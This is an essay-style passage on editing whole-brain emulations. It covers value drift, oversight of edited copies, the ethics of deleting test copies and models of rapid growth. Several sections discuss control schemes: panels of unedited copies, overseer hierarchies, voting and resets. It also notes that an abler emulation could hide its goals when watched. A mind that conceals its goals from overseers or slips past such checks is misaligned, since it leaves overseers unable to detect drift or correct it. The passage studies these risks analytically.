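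The earlier self has the strongest claim to decide, because drift means change that this self would reject. It can also be restored from the saved state whenever a decision is needed. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which is mostly about how artificial minds might keep fixed goals for a very long time, suggests restarting the original mind as a judge and telling it only what it needs to know about the case.

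But the original has missed everything since it was saved, so whoever briefs it could steer its verdict. The paper proposes restarting several copies, briefing them differently, and having some advise on how to brief the others. This would at least reveal when the copies disagree for no good reason.

Unedited copies that have been running all along need less briefing. They may have worked beside the edited copies for months, and could notice changes that nobody would think to report, such as coldness at lunch. But they share the original's blind spots. If the original was vain, her unedited copies are too, and they may all admire an edit that makes a copy vainer.

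Relatives, doctors and other outsiders don't share those blind spots, although they have values and interests of their own. An employer might welcome an edit that made an emulation stop caring about its family. Mennen's proposal for evolutionary search still illustrates a strong reason to involve outsiders. The people willing to run such a search on themselves would be those who weren't horrified by the many broken copies it would produce, and he feared that they would also care less than most about caution and stable goals. Asking their copies would not correct for those attitudes.

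Only the later self knows what life with the edit is like. It seems best to treat its account as evidence but let the earlier self decide, once properly informed, and to let outsiders block edits that would endanger other people.

### Growing and being damaged

Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that people's goals shift throughout their lives without any edits. People rarely mind and are usually pleased, because their goals have improved by their new standards. The reader concluded that an upgraded mind wouldn't mind either.

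This is probably true, but it doesn't show that the change would be good. A reply in the same discussion pointed out that someone who deleted their own intelligence would not regret it afterwards. The writer distinguished between learning new values, which people mostly accept, and changes like removing one's empathy, which would horrify the person beforehand. They placed the loss of any wish for company between the two. A person who lost it and withdrew from society might be content, and the change would not be obviously bad, but few people would choose it.

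Natural change also has limits. One answer to the objection was that few people become sadists over an ordinary life, and even fewer of them have enormous power. A series of edits could change an emulation more than any life changes a person, and could also make it more capable.

*AGI and Lock-in* lists several reasons why human values change, including hunger and other bodily conditions, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments. People are usually most willing to stand by a change that came from an argument, because they can check whether the argument still convinces them. An edit to an emulation's neurotransmitters works more like hunger, because it may change what the emulation wants without giving it a reason to want it.

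The paper suggests three grounds for suspecting that new wishes come from drift rather than learning. The wishes may plainly contradict values that the original stated clearly. The original may hear a fair summary of the wishes and be confident that they break a rule it never wanted broken. Or the verdict may depend on something that should not matter, such as the order in which a copy hears the arguments.

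Grief is a hard case for all of these. Suppose an emulated woman's brother has died, and an edit would halve her grief. Unlike Sotala's upload, she would still know that he was dead. The edit would not contradict any value she had stated, unless she had always held that mourning was a duty.

A fair summary doesn't settle the matter, because another fair summary could get a different reaction. Her unedited self may be relieved to hear that her edited self sleeps through the night and has gone back to work, but appalled to hear that she forgot the anniversary of his death and didn't mind. Suppose the editor tells both facts to 100 unedited copies, changing only the order. If 45 of the 50 who hear about the sleep first approve, but only 15 of the 50 who hear about the anniversary first do, then her current values don't determine whether she would approve.

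For most people, grief eases with time, so the editor could still learn something by letting an unedited copy of her live on for two years and comparing it with a copy that was edited a month ago. If the two feel much the same about the brother, the edit has sped up a change that would have happened anyway. The unedited copy can also tell her whether those two years were worth having. It may say that they were wasted, or that this was when she made peace with her parents.

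The editor should also look at how the edited copies treat the living. If they ring their friends as often as the controls do, and worry as much when one of them is ill, the edit has probably eased the pain without weakening the attachment. If they ring less, it has reduced her grief by making people matter less to her. She would have good reason to consider that damage, even if the edited copies were content.

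Weakening her grief before anyone had died would be more doubtful, because the edit would change how she felt about every later loss, and there would be no natural recovery to compare it with. The distinction between growth and damage works well for extreme cases, but in a case like this one it mainly helps the editor see what to find out, and the woman might reasonably decide either way.

### What the safeguards cost

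Bostrom proposed that a group of emulations use unedited members to oversee edited ones. The group first applies an improvement to a few members. A panel of members without it then studies them, and the rest adopt the improvement only if the panel is satisfied that it has not corrupted the first recipients' motives. Members found to be corrupted get no further improvements and lose their say in important decisions. To catch slow corruption, a panel of original, unmodified members keeps reviewing the others through many later improvements and can have them returned to an earlier state.

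He recognised that the scheme is only as good as its tests. The panel can check a test of character only on minds no abler than those that already exist, but must then use it on abler ones. A clever emulation could also hide its goals when it knew that others were watching. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that testers at least as capable as the mind under test can find and remove any clue that would reveal the test. But after 50 successful edits to its intelligence, an emulation may be more capable than its unedited copies.

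Bostrom proposed a hierarchy in which each level watches a slightly abler one. If there are N ordinary workers and each level of overseers is half the size of the level it watches, there are at most N/2 + N/4 + N/8 + … = N overseers. Oversight then at most doubles the cost of computing, which a rich project with no rivals could afford. But the intermediate levels have had some of the edits, so they may have drifted too, and the unedited originals at the far end have to rely on their reports.

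Voting among copies takes fewer resources, but it works only against random drift. If each of 11 copies has a 20 per cent chance of misjudging a case, independently of the rest, a majority will misjudge it only about 1.2 per cent of the time. If all 11 carry an edit that distorts their judgement in the same way, they will agree on the same wrong answer.

Shulman suggested a way to prevent almost all drift from experience. Each copy of an emulation agrees to be deleted after a limited time, and a fresh copy from the same saved state replaces it, so no copy lives long enough for its experiences to change it much. He imagined a government staffing its army, civil service and police with such copies, whose loyalties would never change.

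Resetting an emulation to a saved copy does not prevent drift caused by edits. If the copy was saved after an edit made the emulation slightly more ruthless, every emulation started from it will be just as ruthless. Resets will also undo any softening that later experience might have caused. Shulman recognized that the method could preserve a dictatorship as easily as a liberal constitution.

Resetting copies to a saved state can prevent latent harm while also hiding it. If a slow fault would drive a copy mad in its third year, a copy that never runs for more than a month after the save won't be affected. This protection lasts only as long as the resets continue, and nobody learns that the fault exists until a copy is allowed to live a full life and goes mad. Resets also limit each copy's knowledge to what was in the saved state and whatever its predecessors wrote down. That is tolerable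 for a guard or a clerk, but hopeless for a scientist in the middle of a ten-year project.

Whether Mennen's long intervals between generations would make his search safer depends on how quickly the improved minds learn to limit drift in their values. Suppose the first generation's values shift by 0.5 standard deviations, and later shifts all go in the same direction. If each shift is half the size of the one before, the total never exceeds 1 standard deviation. If each is only a tenth smaller, the total approaches 5 standard deviations.

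If the improved minds do this work, the second generation will naturally want to protect its own values, including the half-standard-deviation shift from the original's. It would have to treat the original's values as the standard even where it no longer shared them. The intervals also work only if everyone observes them, which is one reason Mennen thought the technology would be safer under heavy regulation or a single owner.

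A formal proof that an edit leaves an emulation's goals unchanged would make most of this unnecessary. Yudkowsky thought that an artificial intelligence with a clean design might improve itself a billion times with such guarantees. One of his readers objected that nobody can predict in general what a complicated program will do. Yudkowsky replied that programmers don't need a method that works for every possible program, only one that works for programs they have written to be understandable.

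The reply is sound, but it offers little reassurance to an emulation, because nobody designed the brain to be understood. *AGI and Lock-in* also notes that human values seem to consist of many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought spread throughout a person's thinking, so there may be no separate part of the brain that an editor could prove to be unchanged. A guarantee that the computer makes no errors would not help either, because an emulation's values can change even when every calculation is correct.

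Bostrom also considered correcting motives directly, which he called emulation modulation. Drugs can already change what people want, to a limited extent. In an emulation, an editor could apply the digital equivalent of a drug to any part of the brain and test its effects in controlled experiments. If a series of edits had made an emulation less kind, another edit might restore its kindness.

Correcting an emulation's values by adjusting its chemistry seems unlikely to be very precise. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on Bostrom's book, doubted that a drug could move someone's values from almost right to right, and thought that anyone who knew how to make one would already understand values well enough to need it much less. The correction could also hide the problem it was meant to solve. If an editor adjusts an emulation's chemistry until its kindness score returns to normal,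 the score is no longer good evidence that the emulation is kind, so the editor would need other measures that had not guided the adjustment.

Researchers would also have to test such corrections on copies, deliberately altering the motives of those minds. Bostrom expected moral objections and regulation to slow that research in particular. Work on intelligence might then advance faster, and emulations could become dangerously capable before anyone had learned how to check or adjust their motives.

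## What is owed to the copies that are discarded

The moral objections Bostrom expected apply to any use of copy-and-test, whether or not the edit alters a copy's motives. Test copies protect an emulation from bad edits by trying them first, and Shulman expected most experimental edits to leave those copies impaired or mentally ill. If the copies are conscious, the procedure moves the harm from one mind to others that were identical to it a moment earlier. Drug trials also expose volunteers to risk for the sake of later patients, but volunteers can leave, and no hospital would approve a trial whose designers expected it to injure most of them.

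### Whether a copy can be harmed

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious, because they think a mind depends on the structure of the computation that produces it, which silicon could carry out as well as cells do. They cite the philosopher David Chalmers, who imagined replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal as the neurons would have. Because the signals stay the same, she still behaves normally and reports that ripe tomatoes look bright red. If only living cells could produce consciousness, hers would have to vanish when a single neuron was replaced, or fade away while she sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers found both outcomes very implausible and concluded that the finished brain would be as conscious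 as the original. His argument bears on emulations because they keep the same pattern of signals in software.

*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) summarises the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's objection that consciousness might depend on how the brain converts information back and forth between electrical and chemical forms, and on the particular hardware that does this. If so, a program might feel nothing unless it reproduced the brain in far finer detail than most supporters of emulation expect to need.

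This possibility also gives a critic an answer to Chalmers. The chips copy each neuron's signals but not its chemistry, so the critic would expect the person's experience to fade while her reports stayed the same. The critic must then accept that someone could reason perfectly well and still be completely wrong about whether she sees colour, which is hard to believe but not contradictory. The case for conscious emulations looks stronger than the case against, but it falls well short of proof.

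In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg suggests that the question will become easier once researchers can ask a human emulation whether it is conscious and in pain. Its answer would probably be weaker evidence than he hopes, because an accurate emulation of someone who would say yes will also say yes, whether or not it feels anything.

Sandberg recommends caution until someone settles the question. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), he proposed a principle of analogy for emulated animals. Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* quotes his rule that researchers should treat them as they would the corresponding animal "absent countervailing evidence". Under this rule, pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse would be as cruel as pinching a real one. He takes the same approach to human emulations and considers their suffering as bad as a human's.

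He would count electrical activity quite unlike the real animal's as countervailing evidence. He told Ars Technica that the counterpart of an epileptic seizure might also suggest that nobody is conscious, though he found that case more worrying. A test copy that had lapsed into one long seizure might therefore feel nothing. But a paranoid or despairing copy would presumably have brain activity much like that of a paranoid or despairing person, so its editor would not have this reason to think it felt nothing.

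Doubting that emulations are conscious does little to defend the argument for self-modification. If emulations feel nothing, the test copies don't suffer, but the emulation that adopts the edit doesn't enjoy its better memory either. An employer who only wants a more productive worker can consistently doubt that any of them are conscious. But anyone who values the procedure for the emulation's own sake has to take the possible suffering of its test copies as seriously as the benefit to the emulation.

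### A death or a forgotten day

Yudkowsky wrote in 2009 of people who change themselves the wrong way "being murdered or suspended to disk" and replaced by an earlier backup. A commenter objected that if the restore came soon after the change, it would be a wasted day one didn't remember, and definitely not a murder. In *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015), a piece of fiction about the terms on which people may run an emulation called LoadBear, rolling him back to a stored state requires his prior consent and is treated much like deleting the running copy.

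Sandberg told Live Science that death is bad because it may involve suffering and because it always ends a person's experience and identity irreversibly. An emulation that dies and restarts from a backup loses only what has happened since the backup, so he calls this a partial death.

Derek Parfit's account of survival explains how a death could be partial. Parfit argued that what matters in survival is a relation other than identity, which Shulman quotes him as defining by psychological connectedness, continuity, or both. Connectedness consists of direct links between a person at one time and a person at another, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of 80 may remember nothing of being five, but she remembers being 60, at 60 she remembered being 40, and so on back to childhood.

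On this account a saved state survives in every copy started from it. A deleted test copy doesn't survive this way, because nobody will remember the test or carry out the plans the copy made during it. Parfit pointed out that some sleeping pills put people in a similar position by erasing their memory of the last half-hour before sleep. The person who wakes up continues the life of the one who swallowed the pill, but not the half-hour that followed. People don't usually spend that half-hour afraid of dying. Parfit thought that having a replica who had split off ten minutes or ten days ago was about as good as ordinary survival, but that having one who had split off forty years ago was much worse.

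Suppose an editor deletes a test copy after an hour, during which it took some memory tests. A fresh copy from the same saved state has the same friends and plans, and all the same memories except those of that hour, so the commenter's description fits well.

Comparing deletion to memory loss fits badly once a copy has run for a year. By then the copy may have learned Portuguese, quarrelled and made up with its sister, or fallen in love with another copy in the experiment. If a living person lost a year of memories, doctors would treat it as a serious injury, and she would still have friends who could tell her about that year. When an experiment ends and everyone in it is deleted, nobody is left who remembers the year.

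A copy that started at 30 and has run for twenty years is 50. Like a twin, it shares a childhood with the fresh copy that would replace it, but its work, its marriage and most of what it cares about came later. Killing it is close to what people ordinarily mean by murder. At a speed-up of 1,000, those twenty years take a little over a week, so the staff outside might easily think of the copy as a recent test run.

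An edit that scrambles a copy's memories or removes its affection for its family could weaken the links as much in an hour as ordinary life does in decades. So the copies that an edit damages most may have the least reason to see a fresh copy as their own survival.

Some people will reject Parfit's account and say that every deletion is a full death. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) notes that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. It also considers the possibility that death is bad in itself, apart from the life it prevents. If it is, keeping tests short does little to reduce the harm. Running 100,000 copies for an hour each produces only about 11 years of experience but 100,000 deaths.

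### Whether the original's consent binds the copy

Every test copy wakes up remembering that it agreed to the experiment. An experimenter might argue from this that the copy has no complaint:

1. Before the copying, the original understands the experiment and freely agrees to it.
2. Each copy continues the original's life, so her agreement is also its own.
3. People can bind their later selves by agreeing to something in advance.
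4. The edit does not cancel the agreement.

Therefore the experimenter may finish the test and discard the copy, even if the copy objects.

The original may not understand what she is agreeing to. She can read about psychosis or interview copies that have experienced it, but neither is the same as having been psychotic. She may also misjudge who will bear the risk. If she tests an edit on 100 copies, 101 minds will remember agreeing, and only one of them will be the original. If she agrees because she expects to wake up as the one who benefits, she has misunderstood the arrangement. She should agree only if she would accept being any of the 101.

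The second and third premises are hard to reconcile. If the copy is a new person, the original had no right to consent on its behalf, just as a woman can't volunteer her twin. Chomanski points out that an emulation can neither accept nor refuse its own creation, since it doesn't exist yet. If the copy is the same person as the original, it can change its mind, just as volunteers in medical research may withdraw however firmly they agreed at the start. To override a copy's objection, an experimenter would have to claim that the copy is similar enough to the original to have consented but not similar enough to withdraw.

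People sometimes make agreements they can't take back. A patient under anaesthetic cannot call off the operation, and some people with recurring mental illness sign instructions telling doctors to treat them even if they later protest. But those agreements normally serve the patient's own interests, whereas copy-and-test would hold an impaired copy to an experiment that benefits somebody else.

The fourth premise is most doubtful when an edit has gone wrong. A copy might object because it is in pain or because the edit has made it paranoid, and an experimenter will be tempted to dismiss every objection as an effect of the edit. An unedited control copy could speak for the edited one, because it woke with the same memories, gave the same consent, and could just as easily have received the edit. If the control sees the impaired copy's condition and says it would want to stop if it were in that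 condition, the experimenter has no good excuse for continuing.

Consent in advance still matters, and testing edits on copies of someone who refused would be much worse. The original person's advance consent seems enough for a short test with mild risks, provided that each copy can quit at any time, but it does not justify continuing over a copy's protests.

### Copies that accept deletion

Shulman describes groups of emulations whose members would willingly accept deletion for the sake of shared aims, which would also make them cheaper to employ. Some would accept it because of their views about survival, while others might put their values above their lives. He suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country once might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments.

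Experimenters could also train emulations to feel this way. Shulman argues that even a selfish emulation would want to do this to its descendants. Suppose A creates B and C and cares about them equally. If B and C care only about themselves, each will sometimes do things that A would regret, such as taking a small benefit that greatly harms the other. A gets more of what it wants if it makes B and C each care about the other as much as about itself.

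Bostrom and Shulman doubt that consent is enough in such cases. They worry that someone could engineer the consent, and that one unusually compliant mind could copy itself until it forms "an enormous exploited underclass".

Suppose that one person in 10,000 regards deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening, and that a laboratory finds her, scans her and makes a million copies. The copies' willingness to be deleted is sincere, because she held this view before anyone thought of scanning her, and it should count for a good deal in deciding what may be done to them. But their agreement adds no evidence that she is right about death, because it is still only one person's opinion, and an experimenter could not use it to justify deleting anyone else.

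Training is more suspicious, because an experimenter with enough copies to practise on might be able to produce consent to almost anything. Yet armies also train people to accept the risk of death, and most of us still consider a soldier's courage her own. It seems to matter more whether the person would have agreed to the training beforehand and can still reconsider afterwards. An experimenter could also give a veto to a version of the emulation saved before the training, as Bostrom and Shulman suggest for changes to digital minds in general.

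A copy that would gladly give way to a fresh one at the end of the week may still care very much whether it is miserable until then. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making minds whose lives will probably be miserable, even if those minds would be glad to have been made.

### Sixty thousand years of impaired life

Suffering and deletion need separate remedies. Storing a failed copy avoids deleting it, but neither storage nor deletion undoes the months it has already spent in terror. The copy felt that terror even though the original never remembers it. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience. Test copies are not even exact repeats, since they soon diverge, so there is little reason to count a hundred frightened copies as one.

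Suppose an editor tests 1,000 edits on 100 copies each for one subjective year, and 60 per cent of the copies become impaired almost at once. The experiment creates 100,000 years of life, and 60,000 of those years, equal to 750 lifetimes of 80 years, are impaired. If all the copies run together at a speed-up of 1,000, the experiment takes about nine hours.

"Impaired" copies range from one that keeps forgetting words to one that believes its friends are plotting against it. If a tenth of the impaired copies were in severe distress, they would experience 6,000 years of it in total. If emulations had only a 10 per cent chance of being conscious, the expected total would still be 600 years.

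Societies don't allow doctors to injure thousands of unwilling people in order to help millions of others, and it is hard to see why the rule should change when the people are copies. This is so even though a successful edit might benefit millions of emulations for centuries, and so might do more good than harm overall. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that limited harm to characters in computer entertainment might be justified where similar treatment of humans would be, but that there may be less excuse for it, because it may be easier to design digital minds that achieve the same goals without suffering. Editors could likewise avoid much of the harm in this example.

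### Stopping early, and testing on less than a person

The simplest improvement is to run fewer copies at first. Copies of one person with the same edit will tend to fail in the same way, so suppose 600 of the 1,000 edits impair every copy that receives them. The editor could run five copies of each edit for a year and start the other 95 only if the first five stay well. That cuts the time lived with impairment from 60,000 years to 3,000. If the editor also stops each test as soon as anyone notices the damage, and noticing takes a month on average, the total falls to 250 years. The experiment now takes two subjective years instead of one, or about 18 hours at a speed-up of 1,000.

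A rule like this doesn't conflict much with the need for large tests. It still takes thousands of copies to rule out a harm that affects one in a thousand, but only a few of them are harmed. The rule gives less protection against slow faults, which could appear after all 100 copies have the edit. Stopping early would also mean rejecting some good edits that cause a bad fortnight before the brain adjusts, and the editor would often be tempted to wait longer.

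Editors could reject other edits before any whole mind receives them. They could first test an edit to the hippocampus in a simulated hippocampus, where it might cause a seizure without anyone there to suffer. Bostrom and Shulman suppose that any significant degree of consciousness requires substantial computation and complexity. If so, a small enough piece of brain is probably safe to experiment on, though nobody can say how small. If such tests caught a third of the harmful edits, they would also remove a third of the impaired years. But a piece of brain has no personality, so the tests would miss subtler harms such as personality changes.

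Sandberg also suggests giving copies virtual painkillers or leaving out the pain system. He told Ars Technica that virtual painkillers might work far better than real ones, because a programmer could omit the pain signals. This would suit research on movement or vision, but it is risky for testing edits, because the test copy would no longer have the same brain as the emulation that adopts the edit. The mice with extra NR2B had better memories but were also more sensitive to lasting pain, and an editor who had switched off pain in every test copy would have missed this. Painkillers also do little for a copy that is paranoid or depressed.

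### Pausing and repair

Pausing a failed copy stops its suffering and leaves open the possibility of helping it later. Some evidence from surgery suggests that pausing a mind doesn't kill it. *Killed by bad philosophy* describes an operation for hard-to-reach brain aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery) in which surgeons cool the brain, stopping all patterned activity between its neurons for up to an hour. Hundreds of reports describe patients who went on to lead high-functioning lives. If a person can survive an hour without this activity, an emulation should be able to survive a pause of any length, since its stored numbers don't decay.

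In the LoadBear story, the recommended procedure for anyone who no longer wants their copy is to pause him and move his state to long-term storage. That would be expensive after a large experiment. At one to three petabytes each, 60,000 impaired copies would fill 60,000 to 180,000 petabytes. An editor might save space by keeping only the original saved state, the edit, and a record of everything each copy saw and heard and of the random noise in its brain. However, the computer could then recover a copy's final state only by running the whole year again, and the copy would go through all of its suffering a second time.

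A copy that nobody ever restarts is no better off than a deleted one. Speaking to Gizmodo, Sandberg asked whether emulations whose existence is not worth experiencing should be switched off or stored indefinitely. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes his argument that if it would be wrong to let a human patient in the same condition die, it would be wrong to switch off the emulation. He feared that laboratories might end up with many emulation "patients" who used a lot of computing power and had no realistic chance of a cure. Pausing makes this less pressing, because a paused patient needs only storage. Pausing seems right for a copy in severe distress, but a copy that is mildly impaired and enjoying its life should be able to choose to keep running.

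Repair would be better than either. The obvious first attempt is to reverse the edit. That wouldn't restore the copy exactly, but it could still make the copy feel better, and the copy would keep its memories of the year. However, the repair is itself an edit, and editors usually test edits by making more copies. If an editor tried a repair on ten new copies for a month, all ten would have a bad month for the sake of one. If the copy can understand the choice and agrees, it would be kinder to try the repair on the copy itself, with a saved state to fall back on.

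### Limits in law

Experimenters will do none of this if they have no reason to care. Chomanski adapts the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability. One person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish, only he can provide it, and he is free to withhold it. A test copy meets all three conditions. It needs a computer to run on, only the experimenter can provide one, and the experimenter can turn that computer off.

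Chomanski uses a thought experiment to argue that such power is not necessarily wrong in itself. A genie offers a man a deal. It will let a frozen embryo grow into a child, but will put a device in its body that can alter its personality or kill it, and the man will hold the controls. He may accept if everyone in his world always acts justly, because he will never misuse the controls, but he must refuse if everyone is cruel. Chomanski concludes that for emulations in general, much depends on the institutions that restrain whoever has the controls. Copy-and-test is a harder case because the test requires the experimenter to use them. Even a perfectly just experimenter will harm many of the copies if most edits do harm.

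The law would therefore have to restrict the experiments themselves as well as abuse by the people who run them. According to Chomanski, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger favours an outright ban on research into artificial consciousness because researchers might create enormous suffering without realising it. Such a ban would prevent emulation altogether. A narrower law could require an editor to test each edit on a few copies before applying it to many, pause any copy that asks to stop, and set aside money to store and treat any that are harmed. The last requirement would also give editors a financial reason to screen edits carefully.

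Someone would have to enforce any protections for discarded copies. Bostrom and Shulman think society may need an equivalent of child protection services for digital minds, since anyone with a suitable computer could create, imprison and mistreat them unseen. Inspectors would have to look inside privately owned machines. To protect the owners' privacy, an inspector could be a digital mind that reports whether it found a crime and then discards its memory of the visit.

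Chomanski prefers competing institutions to a single central authority. He argues that a copy becomes less vulnerable as more independent parties are able to give it what it needs. A law might therefore give every test copy the right to move to another host willing to run it. But a copy cannot ask to move if its experimenter controls every message it sends, so this right would do little unless inspectors could get in and speak to the copy alone.

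## How fast minds would change

Rules that protect test copies would also slow self-modification, because an editor who tries an edit on five copies and waits for the result takes longer than one who starts with all 100. How much the delay matters depends on how quickly rounds of editing and testing could otherwise go. Nobody can measure that speed yet, but simple arithmetic gives some of its limits.

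### Thinking faster and improving faster

When people say that emulations would be fast, they may mean that emulations would think faster, find improvements faster, or use each improvement to help find the next. One can happen without the others. An emulated clerk who runs 1,000 times faster than a human brain gains a thousand years of experience in a calendar year, but may still have the brain design she started with. Emulations that think at human speed could still find improvements quickly if there were enough copies to test thousands of edits at once. They could also adopt a hundred useful edits to their hearing, patience and sense of direction without getting any better at designing edits.

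Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats speed and intelligence as separate. He describes an old argument for a "speed explosion", in which researchers take two years to double the speed of computers and then move onto the faster computers themselves. The next doubling takes one calendar year, the one after that six months, and so on, so speed grows without limit within four years. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would eventually stop this. Manufacturing time would probably limit it much earlier. If each generation of chips takes at least six calendar months to build, however fast its designers think, speed can double at most twice a year.

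### The time for one round

Suppose a round uses N copies, and each lives through a test of T subjective years. At a speed-up of u, no copy can finish in less than T/u calendar years. The computer also has to produce N × T subjective years of life in total. If H is the number of emulations it can run at human speed, it produces H subjective years per calendar year. The round therefore takes at least

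max(T/u, N × T/H)

calendar years. The formula assumes that running an emulation twice as fast takes twice as much hardware. Hanson expects this to hold up to at least a million times human speed.

With 100,000 copies, a test of one subjective year and a speed-up of 1,000, the first limit is about nine hours. To finish that quickly, all the copies would have to run at once at full speed, which requires an H of 100 million, or enough hardware for 100 million emulations at human speed. If H is only 10,000, the computer can run ten copies at a time, so the round takes 10,000 batches of nine hours each, or about ten years. If H is a million, the round takes about five weeks.

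In that last case a higher speed-up would not save the editor any time, because the same hardware could run all 100,000 copies at once at ten times human speed and finish in the same five weeks. A high speed-up helps more with small experiments. With an H of 10,000, an experiment on 39 pairs of copies, which could detect a modest improvement, would get through a subjective year in just under three days.

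Both limits are proportional to T, so a longer test lengthens every round by the same factor. The table gives the time for a round with 100,000 copies and a speed-up of 1,000.

| Length of test (subjective) | H = 10,000 | H = 1 million | H = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 months | 3 days | 44 minutes |
| 1 year | 10 years | 5 weeks | 9 hours |
| 10 years | 100 years | 1 year | 4 days |
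| 20 years | 200 years | 2 years | 1 week |

In the earlier illustration, a one-year test caught 13 per cent of slow faults and a ten-year test caught 75 per cent. With an H of a million, an editor who chooses the ten-year test gets one round a year instead of ten.

Testing in stages saves some of this time. Suppose an editor screens 1,000 edits on a total of 17,000 copies for one subjective month, then tests the best eight on 3,000 copies each for ten subjective years. With an H of a million, the screening takes about 12 hours and the long tests take 88 days. The long tests, which check for harm, use nearly all the computing, so an editor in a hurry would be most tempted to cut them.

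The editor could also start the next round before the long tests finish. With a new edit every month, about three later edits would build on each edit before its tests finished. If that edit failed, the editor would have to discard the later ones or retest them without it.

All these values of H are very large by present standards. One rough assessment from 2026 estimates that a single human emulation would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100 processors, mainly because the state of all the synapses has to fit in memory. Those processors might run it at up to five times human speed. If the world has the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, as the assessment assumes, they could run 2,000 emulations at once and produce at most 10,000 subjective years per calendar year. The round with 100,000 copies would occupy all of them for at least a decade. At two dollars per processor-hour, even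 the 39 pairs would cost between 5 and 27 billion dollars for one subjective year. These figures are only a guide, because the assessment gives a range of 10,000 to 40,000 processors per emulation and relied on an AI model for much of its arithmetic.

Some work takes the same time however fast the researchers think. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives astronomy as an example. If every astronomer thought twice as fast, the result would mostly be more frustration about waiting for telescopes. Mathematicians, by contrast, are held back almost entirely by their own thinking. He also observes that most laboratories close at night so the staff can sleep, which suggests that people limit the pace there more than equipment does.

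Testing an edit, like doing mathematics, can largely proceed without waiting for the physical world, because the copies, their surroundings and their tests are all inside the computer. But an editor who wants to imitate a new drug first needs results from living brains, and anyone who wants more hardware has to wait for a factory to make it. If such waiting takes up a tenth of a research programme's time, running everything else 1,000 times faster speeds up the whole programme less than tenfold.

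### Shulman's model of growth

In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), Shulman modelled a case in which improvements speed up the search for further improvements. He imagined a project whose emulated engineers had become cheaper to run than human engineers were to hire. From then on, its progress would depend on how much computing power it had, since it could make any number of copies of its best engineers.

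The model has three quantities. Knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that anyone has spent on improving the emulation software. Hardware, h, is the amount of computing available, which Shulman treats as fixed in the short run. Efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it depends on knowledge. The project therefore has h × e researchers at work, and knowledge grows at the rate

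ds/dt = h × e(s)

Shulman did not specify how efficiency depends on knowledge, and one reader asked for equations to explain his claims. Efficiency, e, can conveniently be modelled as proportional to sᵃ, where s is knowledge and the exponent a measures how strongly knowledge raises efficiency. Suppose the project starts with 10,000 researcher-years of knowledge and enough hardware for 1,000 emulated researchers.

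| Exponent a | When knowledge doubles, efficiency | Time for the first three doublings of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | rises by 41% | 8.3, 11.7 and 16.6 years |
| 1 | doubles | 6.9 years each |
| 2 | quadruples | 5, 2.5 and 1.25 years |

If the exponent a is below one, knowledge keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If a is exactly one, growth is exponential. If a is above one, each doubling takes less time than the last. When a is 2, the doubling times add up to ten years, so the equation gives infinite knowledge after ten years.

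No real project would reach that point, because running a brain must take some minimum amount of computing. If the software could become at most 1,000 times more efficient, the runaway case would reach that limit after about 9.7 years. Knowledge would then grow at a steady rate of one million researcher-years per year, and further research would not make the emulations more efficient.

Shulman argued that steady doubling would require a very particular relation between knowledge and efficiency, and that ten times as much hardware would turn it into an immediate explosion. With the formula used here, ten times the hardware makes everything happen ten times faster, so the doubling time in the exponential case falls from 6.9 years to about eight months, and the runaway case takes one year instead of ten. But a project with an exponent of ½ still slows down, because the exponent determines whether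 growth speeds up or slows down, regardless of the amount of hardware.

The model probably overstates what a large group of researchers can do, because it treats a thousand researchers working for one year as equal to one researcher working for a thousand. Shulman later qualified this in a talk with Sandberg, who summarised it in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). They argued that 10,000 people working for a year probably couldn't beat 1,000 people working for ten years, because many discoveries depend on earlier ones. If progress rises only with the square root of the number of researchers, growth runs away only when a is greater than 2. Emulations could partly avoid this problem by running a smaller team faster, since each result would be ready sooner for the next researcher to build on.

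Even the runaway case concerns more efficient emulation software rather than better minds. If e rises a thousandfold, the project has a thousand times as many engineers, but none is more capable than the first. More efficient software would still speed up self-modification, because H in the formula for a round is h × e. A thousandfold gain would cut the ten-year round to under four days, even if no one had found a useful edit to the brain itself.

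*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints a 2008 disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky about whether people could make emulations much cheaper without also learning how to upgrade them. Hanson expected emulation projects to find several orders of magnitude of savings by cutting corners and checking that the emulation stayed sane. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who could make an emulation a thousand times cheaper without driving it mad would understand it well enough to upgrade it. Hanson answered that the first emulations would probably include far more detail than they needed.

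Hanson's answer is convincing for the early savings in computation. A programmer can store a synapse's strength with fewer digits, or leave out a chemical that turns out to make no difference, without learning how the brain produces thought. But Yudkowsky is probably right about savings that require reorganising the brain's circuits. Each shortcut is also an edit that could cause latent harm, and an editor who checks only that the emulation still talks sensibly would miss much of it.

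### Growth in numbers, or in ability

Hanson expects emulation to bring huge changes with hardly any redesign of minds. In *The Age of Em* he estimates that the economy would double every few weeks, based on the time factories need to produce their own mass in new equipment and on how much growth sped up in earlier eras. Today an economy can build machines quickly, but new workers take about twenty years to grow up. That delay would disappear once factories could produce workers as fast as machines. Hanson thinks faster thinking alone would add little to growth. He suggests that an era of emulations might last only a year or two by the calendar. At the speed he considers typical, about 1,000 times human speed, that is one or two thousand subjective years, far longer than he expects any one emulation to stay competitive.

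He expects only a few useful tweaks to the brain itself. Emulations would also explore larger reorganisations of their minds, but he wrote in 2008 that they would take the easy gains first and find the remaining problems very hard.

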